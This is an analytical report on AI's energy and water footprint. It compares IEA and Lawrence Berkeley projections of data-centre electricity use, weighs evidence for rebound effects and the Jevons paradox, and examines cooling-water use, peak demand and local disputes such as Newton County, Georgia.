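For chatbots, the most useful figure to add would be the mean energy per prompt. Google could supply it with almost no extra work, because Elsworth and colleagues had to work out each model's total energy and number of prompts to find the median. Multiplying the mean by the number of prompts would give the total energy the app uses for text prompts.

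Energy figures for agents need more detail. Garland and Heneghan want providers to report how many model calls different kinds of request generate and the mean energy of those calls in realistic use. They argue that any published figure should also specify the task, the amount of input and output text, the type of model and hardware, how busy the machines were, and whether the figure includes cooling and reserve capacity. A provider would also have to add the energy of reading cached text, which accounts for most of the range in Bahi's estimate for agentic tasks. Commercial video services would have to publish their own measurements, which none has done yet.

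Energy figures published alone could mislead buyers, because a weak model that gives short answers will look efficient. Yang and Armour therefore want test scores and measured energy reported together. Buyers who saw only the scores could miss large differences in energy use. In one of Yang and Armour's comparisons, a model with reasoning switched on used about 27 times as much GPU energy as another model that scored slightly higher without reasoning.

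Companies keep the design of their models secret for commercial reasons, and a full account of hardware and batching might reveal some of that design. Publishing only the average electricity use per task and the number of model calls would reveal much less, and would correct the largest errors in estimates of total use.

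## How fast total electricity demand is growing, and whether efficiency restrains it

AI companies publish too little about how much energy each task takes or how many tasks they run, so analysts estimate AI's total electricity use by counting machines, or give only a total for all data centres.

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. Use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, while world electricity demand grew by only 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). A later IEA (2026) forecast puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity but accounted for roughly 8% of the growth in demand, or about 70 of some 830 TWh.

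The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period. Both projections imply that growth will slow. Total use would grow by about 14% a year, and use by AI-focused data centres by about 25% a year, half their 2025 rate.

The agency published these projections on 16 April 2026 in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its central projection for 2030 had been 945 TWh a year earlier, and a year of booming investment hardly changed it. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, the only significant revision was to the high-growth "Lift-Off" case. The agency scaled back the early years of that case because companies couldn't build fast enough.

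### From chip shipments to terawatt-hours

For the United States, Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory build a total from the machines upwards. The model in their June 2026 report works like this:

1. They start with market data on how many servers and AI accelerators manufacturers ship. Accelerator shipments were just over 7 million in 2024, and the forecast for 2030 is 19 million.
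2. They assign the accelerators to servers, most of which hold two, four or eight GPUs. Custom chips such as Google's, known as ASICs, go into servers that hold five or six on average.
3. They work out how many servers are running. This is last year's number plus new shipments, minus the servers that have reached the end of their lives. An AI server lasts five years in the central case, so one shipped in 2024 leaves the count in 2029.
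4. They estimate each server's average power draw from its rated maximum, the share of its capacity in use (its utilisation) and the power it draws while idle.
5. They multiply average power by the 8,760 hours in a year, add storage and networking, and multiply by PUE to include cooling and other overhead.

The 10-kilowatt server in the earlier example, which worked a fifth of the time, drew 3.6 kilowatts on average, or about 31,500 kWh over a year. Multiplying by 1.136, the PUE that Smith and colleagues expect for AI data centres in 2030, gives about 35,800 kWh. A million such servers would use about 36 TWh a year, and the central case has nearly 19 million AI servers of various sizes by 2030.

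American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 by this method, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The central case for 2030 is 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues then change one group of assumptions at a time, and finally combine all the low values and all the high ones:

| Case for 2030 | TWh | Change from central case | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 649 | – | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −11% | 10.5% |
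| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2% | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 | −9% | 10.7% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation for servers answering users | 782 | +21% | 14.2% |
| All low values together | 521 | −20% | 9.5% |
| All high values together | 843 | +30% | 15.3% |

The assumptions about idle power and utilisation make the most difference. In the high case, both rise from 20% to 30%. For the 10-kilowatt server, either change alone would raise the average draw from 3.6 to 4.4 kilowatts, and together they raise it to 5.1.

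These assumptions are also among the least supported by evidence. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power might reach 50% of the rated maximum where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported a figure of 20%. If idle power were 50%, the example server would average 6 kilowatts even at 20% utilisation. The published range of 521 to 843 TWh doesn't cover that possibility.

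Smith and colleagues hold server shipments constant, so shorter server lifetimes leave fewer machines running and reduce electricity use. If owners bought extra servers to replace the ones they scrapped, most of that reduction would disappear.

The shipment forecasts are also uncertain. Between successive editions of the market data, the number of accelerators expected in 2030 fell by as much as half, while expected revenue rose. Electricity use need not fall by nearly as much, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips, and part of the drop came from a change in the unit that analysts count. Even so, a test of 15% either way looks narrow given the size of these revisions.

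The Berkeley and IEA central cases are hard to reconcile because together they imply that use outside the United States will grow by less than 4% a year from 2025 to 2030. Smith and colleagues project that American use will grow 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, which leaves about 251 TWh of the IEA's world total for other countries. In 2030, American use of 649 TWh would leave them about 301 TWh of the IEA's 950 TWh.

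That seems unlikely, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. The IEA's 2025 report projected only about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to shipment forecasts, but their figure could be too high because they assign all the custom AI chips in the world forecast to American data centres and don't model a shortage of power to run them. Their central case would need about 148 gigawatts of grid connections by 2030 if data centres use half of their connected capacity on average.

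### The forecast that Bashir and colleagues quoted

In 2024 Bashir and colleagues quoted an IEA forecast that data centres would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but the 2025 figure provides a reasonable check. Another 17% rise from the 2025 level would bring the total to about 567 TWh, which is below the forecast range. Reaching 620 TWh would require 28% growth in one year, and reaching 800 would require 65%.

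Faster American growth doesn't close the gap. Smith and colleagues project that use in the United States will rise 29% in 2026. If use in the rest of the world rose by 17%, the world total would still be only about 596 TWh.

But the old forecast and the new figures don't count the same things. Bashir and colleagues say the range depended partly on "cryptocurrency trends", which suggests that it included cryptocurrency mining. Smith and colleagues leave out mining, which uses a great deal of electricity and has little to do with generative AI.

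The IEA's own figures also suggest a change in what they cover. The forecast that Bashir and colleagues quoted started from 460 TWh in 2022, but a total of 485 TWh in 2025 after 17% growth implies only about 415 TWh in 2024. If both figures covered the same things, data-centre use would have fallen during the first two years of the AI boom. The IEA has also published a lower 2022 estimate of 240 to 340 TWh, which Mytton cites in his review.

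The difference between the two 2022 estimates is 120 to 220 TWh. Subtracting that from the 800 TWh base case leaves 580 to 680 TWh, and 567 TWh is only slightly below that range. The adjustment is crude because mining may have grown since 2022 and the IEA may have had better data by the time of the lower estimate. Still, it suggests the forecast was only somewhat too high.

Mixing these figures also exaggerates past growth. Bashir and colleagues follow an estimate of 204 TWh for 2018 with the 460 TWh for 2022, which implies a 125% rise in four years. With the lower IEA estimate for 2022, the rise is between 18% and 67%. Growth had clearly sped up after the flat years, but much less than their comparison suggests.

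### Fifteen times as much work

Total electricity use depends on two quantities:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. If AI's total electricity use rose by 50% while each task took a tenth of the energy, the amount of work must have risen fifteenfold (15 × 0.1 = 1.5). If the amount of work had stayed the same, total use would have fallen by 90%.

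The fifteenfold figure is only illustrative. The 50% applies to AI-focused data centres, which also train models and keep idle machines running, and some AI runs elsewhere. The tenfold fall is for a given kind of task, but people have been moving to more demanding tasks.

Suppose, for example, that people make 1,000 simple requests in the first year, each using one unit of energy. In the second year, they make 3,000 simple requests at 0.1 units each, which takes 300 units, and run 12 agentic tasks at 100 units each, which adds 1,200. Total energy use has risen by 50%, as in the IEA's figures, but the number of tasks has only tripled. Average energy per task has therefore only halved, even though each simple request uses a tenth of the energy it did before.

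This is consistent with the limited usage data the IEA could find. Major AI providers reported that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had grown fivefold.

Efficiency gains haven't stopped total electricity use from rising. Bashir and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gains contribute to the rise.

### When efficiency raises total use

Economists measure rebound as the share of an expected energy saving that extra use cancels. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which a 5% improvement in energy efficiency across the economy cut energy use by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound was 30% and then 50%. When rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox or "backfire".

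Whether AI reaches that point depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

price elasticity = percentage rise in the amount people buy ÷ percentage fall in price

Suppose electricity is the only cost of running AI, and competition passes every saving on to customers. A 1% cut in energy per task then lowers the price by 1%. If people request 0.5% more tasks as a result, total energy use falls by about 0.5%, but if they request 2% more, it rises by about 1%. Total energy use therefore rises only if the price elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in tasks for each 1% fall in price, is above one.

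The effect of a tenfold gain is very sensitive to elasticity near that threshold. If elasticity stays constant as the price falls, the results are:

| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% lower |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times as many | 21% lower |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | 26% higher |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | 58% higher |

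*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a proposal for greener cryptocurrency. Miners would earn their rewards by doing useful computation, such as the matrix multiplication that AI relies on, instead of solving pointless puzzles. The rewards would subsidize useful computation, making it cheaper. In one of their examples, with an elasticity of 3 and rewards worth a quarter of existing spending on the useful work, total electricity use rises by 20% even though the wasteful mining has stopped.

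That elasticity is invented, and Hull and Sattath found no estimate for matrix multiplication. The closest substitutes are studies of companies renting general-purpose computers in the cloud. A study of Amazon's early cloud service found an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013. More recent studies found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for various groups of machines, and about 0.5 in a market where customers can choose between fixed and fluctuating prices. Most of these estimates are below 1, the range in which efficiency reduces total use, but none measures demand for AI.

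In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report preliminary short-run estimates of the price elasticity of demand for language models that are just above one, the threshold for a Jevons paradox. They nevertheless conclude that there is limited scope for the paradox. When a seller cuts its price, some of its new business comes from customers leaving other sellers, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity of the whole market should therefore be lower than an estimate based on competing sellers.

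These estimates cover only the short run. A company can send a few more requests right after a price cut, but it might take a year to build a new product around cheap AI. Long-run elasticity could be well above one, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Hull and Sattath note that the calculation also changes when electricity is only part of the price. If electricity makes up 10% of the price, better cooling that cut electricity use by 10% would lower the price by only 1%, and elasticity would have to exceed 10 for total electricity use to rise. A Jevons paradox from better cooling is therefore very unlikely. A better algorithm, however, saves expensive chip time as well as electricity. If it lowered the whole cost of a task, the elasticity threshold would return to about one.

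"Efficiency" in AI covers both lower PUE, which almost certainly saves electricity overall, and faster chips and leaner models, which might not.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Bashir and colleagues write that rebound effects and the Jevons paradox have kept efficiency gains from reducing generative AI's energy use. One of the two works they cite for this is a study by Masanet, Koomey and colleagues, which is better known as evidence that efficiency kept electricity use almost flat.

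Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, make the fullest case that rebounds matter for AI. They distinguish direct rebounds, where cheaper AI leads to more use of AI, from indirect ones, where people spend the savings on something else. An economy-wide rebound occurs when a technology changes what whole industries produce. They also point out that people who save an hour by using AI may spend it reading a book or driving to the shops.

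Their evidence for a direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Data centres also used more electricity while their average PUE fell. Rottenberg and colleagues make a similar point about Google, whose fourth generation of AI chips was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the third. Google still warned that AI's energy demand might make its emissions harder to cut.

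Efficiency and total use rose together in these examples, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. People also use more AI when models improve, when friends and colleagues start using them, or when companies give them away to win customers. To measure the effect of efficiency, researchers would need to know how much electricity AI would have used if the same models had been released without the efficiency gains.

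It is a mistake to count all growth in computing as a rebound, because people would have wanted more video and online services in 2018 even if computers had improved more slowly. In the flat years from 2010 to 2018, energy use rose only 6% while computing rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, so energy per unit of computing fell by about 84%. If demand for computing had stayed the same, total energy use would also have fallen by 84%. Since it rose by 6%, the apparent rebound is 107%. By this method, the period that Koomey and Masanet cite as a success for efficiency would count as a Jevons paradox.

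The revenue figures suggest that something besides price was at work in the recent growth too. If prices had fallen tenfold along with energy per task, and people had bought fifteen times as much as a result, their total spending would have risen by 50%. Providers' revenue rose fivefold. For a tenfold price cut to produce that by itself, elasticity would have to be about 1.7, which is higher than any of the published estimates above. More likely, better models and wider adoption made people willing to spend more at any given price. (This is a rough test, because providers don't set prices in proportion to energy.)

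But efficiency also helped make the models better. Bashir and colleagues point to designs such as "mixture of experts", which run only part of a model for each word and let developers build models with trillions of parameters at a manageable cost. Agents that call a model hundreds of times would have been prohibitively expensive at 2023 levels of efficiency, and without these gains the AI boom might not have happened.

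That is plausible, but it does not mean that the next efficiency gain will raise total electricity use. A government deciding whether to encourage efficient chips needs to know the effect of that next gain, and the available elasticities are too low or too uncertain to show that it would increase total use. Smith and colleagues claim only that growing demand for computing has more than offset the efficiency gains.

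Luccioni and colleagues are more cautious than people who cite the Jevons paradox as a law, writing that it has "notable conceptual and empirical limitations" when applied to AI. They agree with Koomey and Masanet that poor data led to exaggerated past forecasts, and they accept that efficiency was largely enough to contain computing's environmental impact. But they argue that generative AI has grown so quickly that efficiency needs help from other measures, such as policies that make resources more expensive. Schön and colleagues also want regulation to turn efficiency gains into net reductions, but their account of rebounds draws heavily on Luccioni and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

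The best reason to expect AI to differ from earlier computing is that demand for it may have no natural limit. People can watch only so much video in a day, but *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no such saturation point, since they can keep working on a harder problem for as long as someone supplies the computing power. It adds that physical limits are making further gains in hardware efficiency harder to achieve. If both claims are right, energy per task will fall more slowly while the number and difficulty of tasks keep rising.

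However, a company will stop adding agents when the next one costs more in computing than it earns, even if there is always another problem to work on. Unlimited work therefore makes a high elasticity of demand more plausible but doesn't establish it.

Another objection, which Masley makes in *Jevons' Paradox*, is that people usually discuss the paradox as if it must be bad. Extra use happens because people get something they want at a price they will pay, and cheap, efficient cars gave millions of people mobility as well as pollution. That's a fair point about the benefits, but it doesn't remove the pollution, and drivers didn't pay for all of it. Whether extra AI use is bad also depends on what the extra tasks are worth and how much damage the electricity does that users don't pay for.

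### What is holding growth back

Even a company with unlimited demand for AI can't expand as fast as it would like. In April 2026 the IEA described a "scramble" for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. The main shortages were:

- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly. A shortage had developed over the previous six months, and the IEA expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.
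- **Chips.** Market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon from which manufacturers build processors, was limiting production.
- **Power equipment.** Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and transformers were also in short supply.
- **Grid connections and permits.** Applications for new data centres were overwhelming planning offices and grid operators, and local opposition was growing.
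- **Money.** Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. The industry can no longer pay for this from its own funds, so construction depends on investors' confidence.

In May, North America's grid watchdog issued a rare Level 3 warning about the risks that large computing loads pose to the grid (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

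Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired plants. Only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images. AI's power demand swings so sharply that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. The developers are also competing for scarce turbines.

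These shortages complicate the argument about efficiency. A company that can't get enough chips or power will probably run every server it can, however efficient its models become. If a better algorithm halves the energy per task, the company can serve twice as many requests on the same machines, and its electricity use may hardly change. This would look like a rebound of nearly 100%, but it would come from a backlog of demand and be weak evidence of how customers respond to lower prices.

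Bashir and colleagues warned in 2024 that electricity growth understated the real demand for AI because chips, equipment and power were in short supply. The IEA now thinks these shortages make the highest-growth near-term scenarios less likely, but that growth could be higher after 2030 if investment relieves them and energy-intensive uses spread quickly. If the shortages ease, companies could respond to a more efficient model by buying fewer chips, a choice they don't have now.

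## How much water data centres take, and where supplies run short

Water shortages are local, unlike the global shortages of chips and gas turbines. Moving water over long distances is rarely practical, so a data centre depends on what the nearest utility can spare. How much water it needs depends largely on how it gets rid of heat.

### Cooling with and without evaporation

A data centre can remove its heat by evaporating water, as in the cooling towers described earlier, or by air cooling. In air cooling, fans blow outdoor air across coils of warm liquid, and refrigeration machines called chillers help in hot weather. Many data centres use both methods.

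"Closed-loop" cooling refers only to the liquid that carries heat away from the chips. The operator can still use dry coolers or evaporation to get that heat out of the building. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre under construction that recirculates water in a closed loop. Its owner has still secured 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day from the local utility for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Around Atlanta, typical requests for closed-loop data centres are 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, compared with as much as 9 million for evaporative ones, according to a Georgia Water Planning presentation. A town that hears a project is "closed-loop" therefore still needs to know how the developer plans to cool the loop.

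Cooling a data centre without evaporating water usually takes more electricity, because fans and chillers have to remove the heat instead. Han and colleagues collected technology companies' own figures, which show water-cooled data centres using 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The gap is smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data centre had an average PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than another of its data centres, which is cooled mainly by evaporation.

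Take the data centre from the earlier example, whose computing equipment uses 10 million kWh a year, with a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.5. If the operator switched to dry cooling, it would save 5 million litres a year on site. If its PUE rose by as much as in Nevada, it would also need 0.77 to 1.22 million kWh more electricity. The effect on total water use depends on the grid. Using the figures for power plants' water consumption from Li and colleagues, the results are:

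| Grid | Litres consumed per kWh | Extra water at power plants (million litres) | Change in total water use (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 3.4–4.0 less |
| US average | 3.1 | 2.4–3.8 | 1.2–2.6 less |
| Washington State | 9.5 | 7.3–11.6 | 2.3–6.6 more |

On an average grid, dry cooling still saves water overall, but water use at power plants offsets at least half of the saving. Washington's figure is probably so high because the state relies on hydropower and the method counts evaporation from reservoirs. Much of that water would evaporate even without data centres, so the last row overstates the extra water use.

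A dry town may benefit from a switch that raises total water use if the power plants are in a wetter basin, so minimising the total isn't always the right goal. Han and colleagues also point out that power plants mostly use water that isn't drinking quality.

Some operators seem to avoid the trade-off. Han and colleagues list five large technology companies whose average WUE in 2024 ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kWh. One company accounted for about 35% of the group's computing energy but 73% of the water consumed by the group's data centres. Another had a slightly lower PUE, 1.08 against 1.09, and used an eighth as much water per kWh. This second company may have built in cooler places, and an annual average can hide heavy electricity use on summer afternoons, but a data centre can clearly be efficient without water-intensive cooling.

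### National totals and projections

American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, up from 21.2 billion in 2014, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres more.

The direct figure comes from a model by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They simulated nine cooling systems using data from 965 weather stations, then combined the results with estimates of where data centres are and how their owners cool them. The simulations assume that equipment works as designed, which the researchers admit is rare. For one system common in hyperscale data centres, the huge ones run by the largest technology companies, some companies report using 0.1 to 0.3 litres of water per kWh, much more than the model predicts. Using 0.2 instead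 would raise the average for all hyperscale data centres from 0.32 to 0.40 litres per kWh, so the national total may be somewhat low.

Shehabi and colleagues estimated indirect water use at about 800 billion litres by multiplying 176 TWh of electricity by 4.52 litres per kWh, a rate that includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. The lower national average that Li and colleagues use would give about 550 billion litres.

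Masley's estimate for the same year is lower still, at 280 to 350 billion litres including power plants. His figure for direct use, about 69 billion litres, is close to the Berkeley one. Using the Berkeley total instead of his would raise data centres' share of American freshwater consumption from 0.2% to between 0.5 and 0.6%, which is still small.

Projections for direct use vary with the year and with what they count:

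| Source | What it covers | Year | Billion litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues | Consumption by hyperscale data centres | 2028 | 60–124 |
| Li and colleagues, citing the Berkeley report | Consumption by all US data centres | 2028 | 150–280 |
| Han and colleagues | Consumption by all US data centres | 2030 | 230–420 |
| Han and colleagues | Withdrawal by all US data centres | 2030 | 300–570 |

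Han and colleagues assume that data centres keep using as much water per kWh as in 2024. If water use per kWh fell by 10% a year, the 2030 totals would be about half as large. Without that improvement, data centres would account for 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw and 4 to 7% of the water their customers consume. The share of consumption is much larger because data centres return so little of the water they withdraw.

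Smith and colleagues updated the Berkeley electricity estimates in June 2026 but gave no new estimate for water. Their central figure for electricity use in 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range the laboratory published in 2024, so the growth of AI since then is not a strong reason to discard the older water projections.

Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 (a cubic metre is 1,000 litres), about half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats this figure as AI's "water footprint" without saying that it measures withdrawal. Power plants would take in and then return nearly all of this water. Li and colleagues put consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9% of the withdrawal, and only 0.09 to 0.14 billion of that would evaporate at data centres.

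### What 65 data centres reported

National averages are little help to a town that wants to know how much water one data centre will take. In September 2026, Cooley and Shimabuku published figures for 65 facilities around the world, gathered from Google's and Microsoft's reports and from Han and colleagues.

The data centres' withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons a day (about 1,000 litres), less than a few households use, to 3.9 million gallons (about 15 million litres). The median was 121,000 gallons (458,000 litres). The mean was higher, at 436,000 gallons, because a few facilities withdrew far more than the rest. About 76% of the total was drinking-quality water, and the rest included recycled water and seawater.

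Only 36 of the facilities reported how much water they consumed. They consumed between 10 and 94% of the water they withdrew, with a median of 74%. Cooley and Shimabuku applied that median to the other 29 facilities. The mean was only 59%, so the median doesn't describe every site.

Industry representatives have told California legislators that most data centres use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In the Pacific Institute's dataset of 65 data centres, 91% used more than the average large American office building's 18,000 gallons a day, and the median used 6.7 times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the office figure is from 2012 and some entries in the dataset may cover a whole campus of data centres. The 65 data centres belong to very large companies, while the Virginia study may have included many smaller buildings. Both claims could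 be true of the data centres they cover, but the Pacific Institute's figures are more relevant to a town considering a large new one.

### From five drops to a bottle of water

Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water for a median text prompt, which the company likens to five drops, covers only on-site cooling. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the building's overhead from the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity and multiplying the rest by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of Google's data centres.

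Adding indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times the direct amount, the range in Cooley and Shimabuku's review, gives:

- **Low:** 0.26 + (2.4 × 0.26) = 0.9 millilitres
- **High:** 0.26 + (12 × 0.26) = 3.4 millilitres

For Google, the answer is probably near the low end, because the ratio tends to be highest where a data centre evaporates little on site, and Google's average WUE is about three times the modelled American average. Reaching 3.4 millilitres would require power plants to consume 13 litres per kWh, more than Li and colleagues give for any place they studied. The earlier estimate of about four times Google's figure, or 1.0 millilitre, is more realistic, and using the Berkeley figure of 4.5 litres per kWh would raise it only to 1.3 millilitres.

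The popular claim that ChatGPT "drinks" a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 questions comes from the same paper by Li and colleagues. They estimated the water consumed by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, when it wrote a medium-length response of 150 to 300 words. They assumed that each response took 4 Wh of server electricity, and used Microsoft's figures for its data centres:

on site: 4 Wh × 0.55 litres per kWh = 2.2 millilitres

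at power plants: 4 Wh × 1.17 (PUE) × 3.14 litres per kWh = 14.7 millilitres

At the American average, each response uses a total of 16.9 millilitres of water, so half a litre is enough for about 30 responses. The same amount would be enough for about 10 in Washington State and 70 in Ireland.

That total is 65 times Google's figure. Including the water used by power plants makes about a fourfold difference, and the remaining factor of about 17 comes mostly from the assumed electricity use. OpenAI had estimated that GPT-3 needed 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, and Li and colleagues took the resulting 4 Wh per page as a cautious estimate for a whole response. Google's median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as it did a year later, or about 8 Wh. The claim was therefore reasonable for an old model but is a poor estimate for a short question to an efficient chatbot now.

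The German Informatics Society's *Expert Assessment* cites a higher figure from the French company Mistral, which reported in 2025 that a 400-token answer took 45 millilitres of water, including indirect use. Longer answers and agentic tasks take more water, roughly in proportion to the electricity they use.

People also misquote the original claim. The University of Georgia's CAES Field Report page *How data centers impact surface and ground waters* gives 16 ounces (473 millilitres) of water for a single AI query, 28 times what Li and colleagues estimated for an average response in the United States.

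Comparing data centres' water use with drinking water can mislead, because people use far more water for washing and flushing than for drinking. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would consume 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres of water in 2025, as much as 1.2 million people drink in a year. Georgia's planners assume that each person uses 100 gallons (379 litres) a day for all purposes, and at that rate the same volume would supply only about 10,000 to 11,000 people for a year.

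### Are companies building where water is scarce?

Water stress is the share of an area's renewable water supply that people withdraw. The World Resources Institute, whose maps many analysts use, calls stress "high" above 40% and "extremely high" above 80%. If a river basin has a renewable supply of 100 billion litres a year and people withdraw 45 billion, its stress is 45%. A data centre that withdrew another 0.5 billion litres a year would raise it to 45.5%.

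About two-thirds of the American data centres that companies had built or begun developing since 2022 were in areas of high water stress, according to a 2025 Bloomberg analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite. An earlier study by the research group Planet Tracker found nearly a third of all American data centres in such areas. Companies may therefore be building in these areas more often, although comparing counts from two organisations is not a reliable way to measure a trend. Cooley and Shimabuku conclude that water has not been a major factor in where developers build.

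The two-thirds figure is alarming, but people often read too much into it. It counts data centres rather than the water they use, so a dry-cooled building counts as much as one that evaporates a million gallons a day. Google's policy, for example, is to use air cooling during normal operations at new data centres in areas of high water stress. The figure also includes projects in development, some of which will never go ahead. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* omits this detail when it describes the figure as two-thirds of new "construction". An area can also be under high water stress almost entirely because of farming.

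A better measure would give each litre more weight where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites research that did this using 2018 data. The American West and Southwest held about 20% of the country's servers but accounted for around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint, so an average server there had about nine times the footprint of one elsewhere. On-site cooling made up about 25% of the footprint by volume but more than 40% after weighting. The figures predate the AI boom, but they show that moving a data centre can reduce its scarcity-weighted footprint far more than making it slightly more efficient.

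### The hottest day of the year

A water utility has to build for its busiest day, when people are watering gardens and data centres are evaporating the most. Engineers describe this with a peaking factor:

peaking factor = water used on the busiest day ÷ average daily use

Han and colleagues found that a data centre's water use on its busiest day often reaches 6 times its daily average and sometimes exceeds 10 times, while for hospitals the ratio is typically below 3. At a ratio of 6, the median data centre in the Pacific Institute's dataset would need 726,000 gallons on its busiest day. That would take most of the average spare capacity of water systems serving between 10,001 and 50,000 people, which was 840,000 gallons a day in a 2006 federal survey, the most recent of its kind.

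Low annual water use can be misleading. A data centre that evaporates water for only a few weeks a year may have an excellent water usage effectiveness (WUE) and still need a new treatment plant to meet its peak demand.

Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030, or 227 to 604 million if they cut their water use per kWh by 10% a year. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day, whereas data centres would use their full amount only on the hottest days. Operators rarely disclose their peak demand, so the estimates depend on peaking factors that the researchers inferred from utility and planning records.

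Han and colleagues value this capacity at around $10 billion, with a high estimate of $58 billion. Technology companies can afford that, but they can't always get the water quickly. One Indiana project to add 25 million gallons a day will take about six years, and finding and developing a new source can take 20. If the water isn't available, the operator can use dry cooling, but that uses more electricity on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are also running.

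Supplies can run short because a water system lacks capacity, even where there is plenty of water. For example, a town beside a full reservoir can run short if its treatment plant is too small.

### Newton County and three other disputes

Newton County, east of Atlanta, has become the best-known American example of a data centre harming a water supply. News reports often conflate an allegation about private wells there, a forecast for the public supply and a documented lack of spare capacity.

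Meta broke ground on a data centre there in 2018. Families nearby have reported hauling water and replacing appliances clogged with sediment from their wells, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them sued in September 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026). Meta says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties. Because both sides have an interest in the outcome, settling the dispute would require an independent hydrologist with records of the wells' water levels and quality from before and after construction. Even if the families are right, dirty water from construction would be damage to their wells rather than depletion of the aquifer.

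The public supply comes from a different source, a reservoir that only rain refills, according to Futurism's *Running Dry*. Reports differ on how much of that supply Meta uses. The head of the county's water authority put it at about 10% of daily use in a New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, while WSB-TV reported 102,000 gallons a day, or about 2%. The figures may refer to different years, or one may be peak use and the other average use.

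The same New York Times article reports a forecast that the county will have a water deficit by 2030. In their joint water analysis (2024), Newton County, the Newton County Water & Sewerage Authority, and the City of Covington caution against basing policy or budget decisions solely on its projections.

The lack of spare capacity is better documented. Han and colleagues note that when another data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". WSB-TV's figures imply that the whole county uses about 5 million gallons a day, so the request may have exceeded the county's total use. The authority has applied for a state loan to extend its mains for expected growth, according to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's *Notice of No Significant Impact on the Environment*, but new mains won't increase the reservoir's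 supply. In May 2026 the regional water council also had a Level 1 drought declaration, the mildest of Georgia's three levels, on its agenda (Middle Ocmulgee Council, 2026). Drought would have strained the reservoir with or without Meta.

Official records weaken residents' complaint about a data centre campus in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta. Skibell (2026), in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*, reports that the QTS campus took nearly 30 million gallons before anyone billed it, and that neighbours had noticed low water pressure. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* accepts that there were billing and metering problems but denies any effect on household pressure. The county produces about 17.3 million gallons a day and is permitted to produce 22.8 million, so the missing water was less than two days' production. The metering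 failure was serious, but the campus didn't exhaust the county's supply.

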